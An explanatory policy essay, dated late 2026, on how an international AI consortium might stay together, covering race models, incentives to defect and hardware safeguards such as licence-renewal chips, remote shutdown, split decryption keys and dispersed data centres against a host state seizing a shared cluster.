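In September 2026, prominent researchers warned governments about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, counts 22 authors and reports that they think that within two years AI could do most complex AI research projects that take people months.

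AI researchers worry that a small lead in AI could become a decisive advantage for one company or state, InfoCom reports. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) gives cyberspace as their example of a field where this could happen. But they also call the effects uncertain and note that building supply chains would take time. Limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could all slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

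The warning is mainly evidence of what well-informed people fear. The people who wrote it know the companies' systems better than almost anyone, but several work for those companies. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, often named with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, did not take part.

Experience so far doesn't support the third premise. The United States has led in AI for more than three years without gaining lasting dominance over China. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may first speed up in narrow tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while messier work changes slowly. But superintelligence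 could give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, according to an AI Frontiers commentary that otherwise describes AI's strategic value as gradual.

The third premise is most plausible for cyber attacks, because an attacker can use a better model within hours without building a factory. An army of machines would take much longer to build, and rivals would see it coming. But a few years' lead with today's AI is weak evidence about the far more capable systems that worry the 22 authors.

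### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a formal model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the care that team took. If the AI is unsafe, everyone gets nothing.

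The teams also differ in how much they mind losing to one another, which the model calls enmity, e. When e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If n teams compete and nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each team chooses

care = μ ÷ (n × e).

If all the teams know one another's skill, the winner's care depends on its lead over the second-best team:

care = lead ÷ e.

The average lead is μ ÷ (n + 1). With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance that the winning AI is safe would be:

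| Number of rivals | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 11% | 10% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous, which favours a consortium that turns several competitors into one project. More surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their relative positions. A team that knows it is just behind can see how much care it would have to give up to overtake the leader, and the leader gives up care to stay ahead.

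Partners in a joint cluster would learn a lot about one another's skill because their engineers would work side by side. Four equal members who didn't know which of them was strongest would each put their own chance of winning at 0.25, and under the staying condition none would gain by leaving, even without a penalty. But if working together taught one of them that its chance was 0.4, a penalty of 10 would not keep it in.

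The model doesn't show that inspections do harm, because its teams learn about one another's skill but can't make agreements, whereas inspectors mainly check whether partners keep their promises. It does suggest that owning part of a rival's success would make teams more careful, since halving the enmity between them doubles the care they take, up to the maximum. Forethought's offer of shares to countries outside the project would reduce enmity in this way. The model assumes that winning the race is worth far more than coming second, so it can't be evidence that frontier AI is winner-take-most.

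Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). The companies would face the same temptation as consortium members, since each would gain more by speeding up if the others kept their word.

### Leaving because of a false belief

Governments act on what they believe about q and W. Suppose the member with a quarter share thinks its chance of winning alone is 0.5, when it is really 0.1. With a penalty of 10, it expects leaving to be worth 40. Leaving is really worth nothing on average, and the member gives up the 25 it could expect from staying. By the time it finds out, the consortium has lost a member and may no longer serve its purpose.

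A member may also leave because it thinks someone else will. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that a partner will leave and win everything, its quarter share is worth only 15, and it will leave once its own chance of winning passes 0.25. Its partners can work this out and have the same reason to leave first. A consortium could break up this way even if every member privately doubted that AI was winner-take-most, provided each thought the others believed it.

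Governments may not get evidence in time to correct the mistake. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that an AI system could start to amplify its own progress before anyone saw an acceleration, and that progress can also be fast without this effect. A government that saw no acceleration therefore could not rule out that a partner was about to pull ahead.

Many people who advise governments already take the idea seriously. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that many leading AI researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution, because they think it will automate its own research. The 22-author paper warns that even the prospect of a decisive advantage could start an international conflict.

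A country that expects the United States to win the AI race alone has a strong reason to join a consortium, even for a small share, since it would otherwise get very little.

### Why a leading country might join

The United States seems to have the least reason to join. With 52 per cent of the shares, V and W at 100 and a penalty of 10, it would do better alone if its chance of winning were above 0.62, and American companies have made every leading model so far.

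The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over only a few decisions and leave daily control to the United States. The partners would share the cost and supply researchers who might refuse to help a purely American project. The United States would get the most advanced chips first, and ASML and TSMC might expand production for it. In the staying condition, the plan makes V larger without making the American share much smaller.

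The partners could also make going alone less attractive. They could withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. Some could threaten cyber attacks or strikes on data centres. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they think a rival is about to build superintelligence.

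Forethought also argues that if American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, the main attraction of an international project is sharing the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will pay much more for a secure supply chain and take their partners' threats more seriously. An international project is more likely if they expect an intelligence explosion, but they are more likely to expect AI to be like electricity. Expecting an intelligence explosion also makes winning alone look most valuable, so the expectation that leads the United States to join could later lead it to leave.

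Uncertainty is another reason to hesitate before signing a binding treaty. Clark's *Import AI 473* summarises RAND's advice that the United States should preserve its "Freedom of Action" because nobody yet knows the best strategy for superintelligence. A binding treaty would limit that freedom. A treaty with a one-year exit clause like Urenco's, or one that requires new funding every few years, would limit it less but would also protect the partners less.

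### Why the strongest member is hardest to punish

The other eight founders in the Forethought plan would hold 15 per cent between them, or about 2 per cent each. With a penalty of 10, a member with 2 per cent would leave once its chance of winning passed 0.12. New Zealand's chance of winning an AI race alone is close to zero, so even a small penalty would keep it in. The United States is the member most likely to win and would be the hardest for its partners to penalise.

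Under the plan, half of the data centres would be on American soil, and American companies would probably do much of the development. If the United States left, the remaining members would lose much of what made the project valuable, and they would have little to withhold except the chip supply chain. Losing access to new chips would be a serious penalty, but it would take effect slowly, because the chips already installed could train leading models for up to about two years. If the United States expected to win before then, the penalty would hardly deter it.

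The partners would also lose money and security by punishing the United States. The Netherlands would lose some of ASML's best customers. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and it relies on American troops for its defence. Each partner would prefer to leave the punishment to the others, and the United States could offer one of them cheap access to its models in return for staying out of the dispute. The threat works better if the partners agree on the penalty while the United States still wants them to join.

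MacAskill and Hadshar give a reason to prefer several governments to one. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to rule the project as an autocrat, and four leaders would have to agree to it, the chance that all four do is 0.2⁴, or less than 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the leaders' intentions are unrelated, and it applies only to decisions that need several governments. The strongest member can leave without anyone's agreement, so the risk that its leader leaves in order to rule as an autocrat remains 20 per cent, less whatever the partners' threats can deter.

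## Remote shutdown, split keys and spread-out sites as substitutes

Sanctions and chip embargoes would take months to hurt a host state that seized a joint cluster, but the host might need only days to misuse it. The partners could act faster with measures they had installed before the dispute. Under Forethought's proposal, all nine founders would have "kill switches" for the project's data centres, no government could decrypt the weights alone, and half the computing power would be outside the United States.

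Enrichment plants had no equivalent of remote shutdown switches or encryption. Uranium cannot be encrypted, and shutting centrifuges down from abroad could break many of them. AI chips can be stopped and restarted without damage, so partners could use a shutdown as a warning and reverse it the next day.

### Chips that need permission to run

Remote shutdown means that owners outside the host state can disable a cluster's chips. The obvious way is to send the chips a command to stop, but the command has to arrive, and the host controls the site's connections. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, reverses the default, so that a chip runs only as long as it keeps receiving permission. This is licence renewal, and it works in five steps:

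1. The chip generates a long random number, which it has almost certainly never used before.
2. The operator sends the number to whoever issues licences.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up a little of the allowance, and at zero the chip stops.

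An old licence is useless because it matches an old number. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie would put thousands of independent copies of this circuit in each chip. Ten thousand would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors.

Suppose each licence covers one day's work at full speed. A host that seized 100,000 H100s would need about 116 renewals to train a model with 10²⁷ operations, so the partners could easily stop it. They would have much less power to stop it from using a finished model. A host that seized the cluster just after a renewal could run the model for a day, or for a week if licences lasted a week, and a week may be enough for a serious cyber attack.

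With very short licences, a broken connection could stop the whole cluster even when its users are honest. Petrie suggests making licences last long enough, perhaps some days, to restore contact by another route. Each renewal also sends out roughly 10 kilobytes. If that figure is per chip, 100,000 chips would send a gigabyte, which would take over two hours on a link capped at 1 megabit a second to protect the weights.

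The owners must also decide who signs. One option that Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss is a licence from the government of the country where the chip is meant to run. That would help against smugglers, but a host state that seized a cluster would then be issuing its own licences. With nine founders the main choices are:

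| Signatures needed to renew | Founders who must refuse to stop the chips | Can the host keep the chips running? |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | Any one | No |
| Six of nine | Any four | Only with five other founders |
| One of nine | All nine | Yes, by signing for itself |

Forethought says only that the leaders of all founding members would have access to the switches, which most naturally means that any one of them could stop the chips. However many signatures the rule requires, it would protect the partners better if a host couldn't sign for chips in its own territory.

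A licence can't recall a model that someone has already copied, or stop it from running on chips outside the scheme. It also can't distinguish permitted from forbidden work unless the owners combine it with a way to check what the chips are doing.

### How close licences are to working

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that a firmware update could add a simple form of licensing to existing chips within a year, if they already had some fairly common security features. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which a chip with an expired licence runs at reduced capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, with a separate processor that could enforce agreed rules.

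These are still designs. Petrie expects the hardware to take years to develop, and new chips would then need more time to replace old ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licence renewal as a "pause button" for governments or an international body, but says chip makers would probably include it only if a law or treaty required them to.

Only chip tracking is in use as of late 2026. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

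American legislation is at the same stage. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes a March version that gives officials up to a year to impose the requirement and allows periodic audits as one way to meet it.

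Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the act would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Congressman Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the act, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence. He had raised the idea in May 2025, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* described licence checks as much harder to build than location tracking.

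### Splitting the key

Under the Forethought plan, two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model's weights. The owners could encrypt the weights with a short key and divide the key among themselves. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key like this in 1979.

A straight line illustrates how to split a secret. If the secret is 7, a trusted device picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each owner one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two owners can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One owner alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

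For six out of nine, the device uses a curve instead:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret and the other five numbers are random. Each founder gets one point. Six points give six equations, which are enough to find the six unknown numbers. Five points leave every value of s equally possible. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, which makes this exactly true.)

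Any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights together, but five could not. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, would therefore need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany to join them. Those four could block decryption if they all refused. Any six of the other eight founders could also decrypt the weights without the United States, and decryption would still be possible if three founders lost their key shares.

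The mathematics of splitting keys is the most mature part of these proposals. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, has long protected the backup of an important internet key by dividing access among seven people, any five of whom can restore it.

A split key protects a model's weights only while they are stored. Computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model, so the weights must be decrypted somewhere while the model is in use. A cluster that served its members every day would have its best model decrypted all day, and a model in training is decrypted for months. The founders would also find it hard to withdraw their consent, because anyone who keeps the decrypted weights no longer needs the key.

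The owners would therefore need chips that decrypt the weights internally and hide them from the machine's operator. Today's commercial chips couldn't reliably do this against a host state that has physical possession of them. Forethought makes its proposal conditional on technical feasibility.

Remote shutdown and split keys work better together. When a chip loses power, the weights in its memory disappear. A host with no other decrypted copy would then need the help of five other founders to restart the model.

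### Spreading the sites

The owners could also put data centres in several countries, so that no host could seize all the computing power. Europe already has public AI computers in several countries, including Jupiter in Germany, which has 24,000 chips. Abecassis and colleagues report that data centres in different countries can share some training work. They cite a project by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol in which each side keeps control of its own data and machines. Computing power concentrated in one place still performs somewhat better.

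Spreading a cluster across several host countries reduces the share of the chips that any one host can seize, but if every site runs the full model, it also gives more governments a chance to take the model. Suppose each host has a 1 per cent chance of seizing its site in a given year, independently of the others. With one site, the partners have a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. With five equal sites, they have a 4.9 per cent chance of losing at least one, which would usually mean losing a fifth of their chips. The chance that some government takes the model also rises from 1 to 4.9 per cent, although the partners would still have it too.

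Splitting a very large cluster between two hosts would still leave each with a very large cluster. Leading company clusters have had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed, so owners would have to divide a cluster of that size among more than ten hosts to keep any one of them from training a leading model alone.

### A threat to whoever depends on the cluster

If several governments can stop a cluster, every hospital and bank that uses it depends on all of them. Kill switches may also be a security risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that they would be "a gift to hackers". Nvidia has a commercial interest in unrestricted chips, but a system that can disable a whole cluster is an attractive target.

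Aarne and Petrie worry more about the governments. A government whose approval was required for every renewal could refuse until the others gave it what it wanted. This would be most dangerous if that government had secretly freed its own chips from the restrictions, because it could then disable everyone else's while its own kept running.

The risk of a wrongful shutdown depends on how many founders must refuse to sign before the chips stop. If any one of nine could stop them, and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so for a bad reason, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 8.6 per cent a year. If four had to refuse, and their reasons were unrelated, it would be about one in 800,000. The one in 800,000 estimate is much too low, because governments' reasons are often related, for example in a trade dispute with the United States. Requiring four refusals would still reduce the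 risk a lot.

Aarne and Petrie suggest ways to reduce the danger. If members disagreed about new rules, a majority, or even a single government, could extend the existing permission. Permissions could last three months to leave time for negotiation. The chips could also guarantee a minimum of computing that nobody could take away, such as small clusters or running approved models, although Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build at first.

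Each of these concessions would also help a host that had seized the cluster. With three-month permissions, the host could keep using it for up to three months, and a guaranteed right to run approved models would let it run the model it had just taken. The owners could protect hospitals more safely by keeping an older model available on separate chips and applying the shutdown switch only to the newest model. A host could still misuse the older model but would gain much less.

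Aarne and Petrie also expect that governments convinced of AI's dangers will control computing power anyway, and that several governments would find it harder to abuse that power than one would. An American bill from July 2026 is an example of control by one government. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down the most powerful models, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Foreign users of an American model would depend on the department's decision but have no vote in it.

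Even so, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on inspection alone would often be more stable than one enforced by locks. If one side cheats, the other can drop its own restrictions immediately, whereas locks might hold back the honest side for longer. But they assume two blocs that could both race if the agreement failed. New Zealand couldn't race, so it would gain little from that freedom and would have more use for a lock.

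### Half the data centres in the United States

Under the Forethought plan, the United States is the member most able to seize the data centres. Forethought gives the example of the US taking full control of them after the project creates AGI. The partners couldn't outvote it, so the switches would have to work without a vote. The draft treaty doesn't mention the switches or the split key, and provides only for where the computing power goes.

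On the first day, the partners could shut down the American sites, or refuse to renew the sites' licences and let them run out. They could also withhold their shares of the key. If they had copies of the encrypted weights, six of them could decrypt the model and keep running it at the sites outside the United States.

During the first month, the American half of the project would be idle, but the government would still have access to most of the world's AI computing power. The project's shutdown switches would not affect those other chips, and the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad. If the model had been running on American soil on the day of the seizure, the government might be able to move it to those chips. If the weights had stayed locked, the government would not have the model.

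By the end of the first year, the United States could probably train a replacement model, since American companies would have done much of the development. But by then, a refusal by the Dutch, Japanese and South Koreans to supply equipment and memory would be starting to hurt.

The outcome in this case depends on the split key, which works only if the newest model is never decrypted where the United States could copy it. The partners could ask for that model to be trained and run only at the sites outside the country, but the United States would probably refuse, because hosting half the data centres is part of what the plan offers it. Chips that could keep the weights from their operator would be a better solution, but the partners would have to trust the chips' American designers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock if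 the two processors disagreed.

### Mid-sized economies without a superpower

Suppose five middle-sized countries each host 100,000 H100-equivalents, the minimum planned for a European gigafactory. If one seized its own site, the others could, on the first day, refuse licences to run its chips, cut its link to the shared network and carry on with four-fifths of the chips. Splitting the key to the model weights wouldn't matter if each member's licence to the model already gave it a copy of them.

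In the first month, the host could fine-tune its copy of the model and run it for many users if its chips still worked. Without those chips, it would have far fewer domestic alternatives than the United States, though it could try to rent chips abroad. Over the first year, it would need new hardware and would have to replace a large share of the money its partners used to provide.

Dispersal is the deciding factor in this case, because the host would gain only the fifth of the chips already on its soil and lose the use of the rest. This protection would be weaker under the Oxford blueprint, which favors a small number of core sites, fewer than one per member, to bring enough talented people together. With two equal core sites, a host could take half the computing power and many of the staff.

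The partners would also depend on an outsider, the United States. The blueprint assumes that American companies will keep selling them chips, and after a seizure Washington could supply either side or neither. If an American company built the licence system and Washington controlled the signing key, Washington could stop all five sites without seizing any of them. To prevent this, members would need to hold the keys themselves before they bought the chips.

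### A private cluster abroad

Suppose an American AI company runs a cluster in a Gulf state whose sovereign fund owns a quarter of the site. The host government could seize the cluster, and the fund might end up with a larger share. An investor from any other country could claim compensation but would have no way to stop the chips.

The company could act on the first day without consulting anyone, because it alone would hold the keys. It could cut the site off from its own network and stop sending models there, but it couldn't recall weights that the host had already copied. During the first month, tracking software might show whether the chips had moved, but it couldn't turn them off.

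The American government could meanwhile stop new shipments. On 17 November 2026 it said it would restrict exports of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Unless the host found another supplier, it would spend the first year with an ageing cluster and little chance of replacing it.

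If the chips required licence renewal, that would decide this case, because the host would have few other chips to use. Without it, the outcome in the first month depends on which models the company kept at the site, and over the rest of the year on American control of the chip supply.

The host and its fund may worry more about an American shutdown than the company worries about a seizure. Industry executives already say that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, and a compulsory licence would probably deter buyers more. Sharing control between two governments wouldn't solve the problem, because either could stop the cluster if both had to sign, and the host could keep a seized cluster running if one signature were enough. A consortium with nine members can choose a threshold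 in between, such as six signatures.
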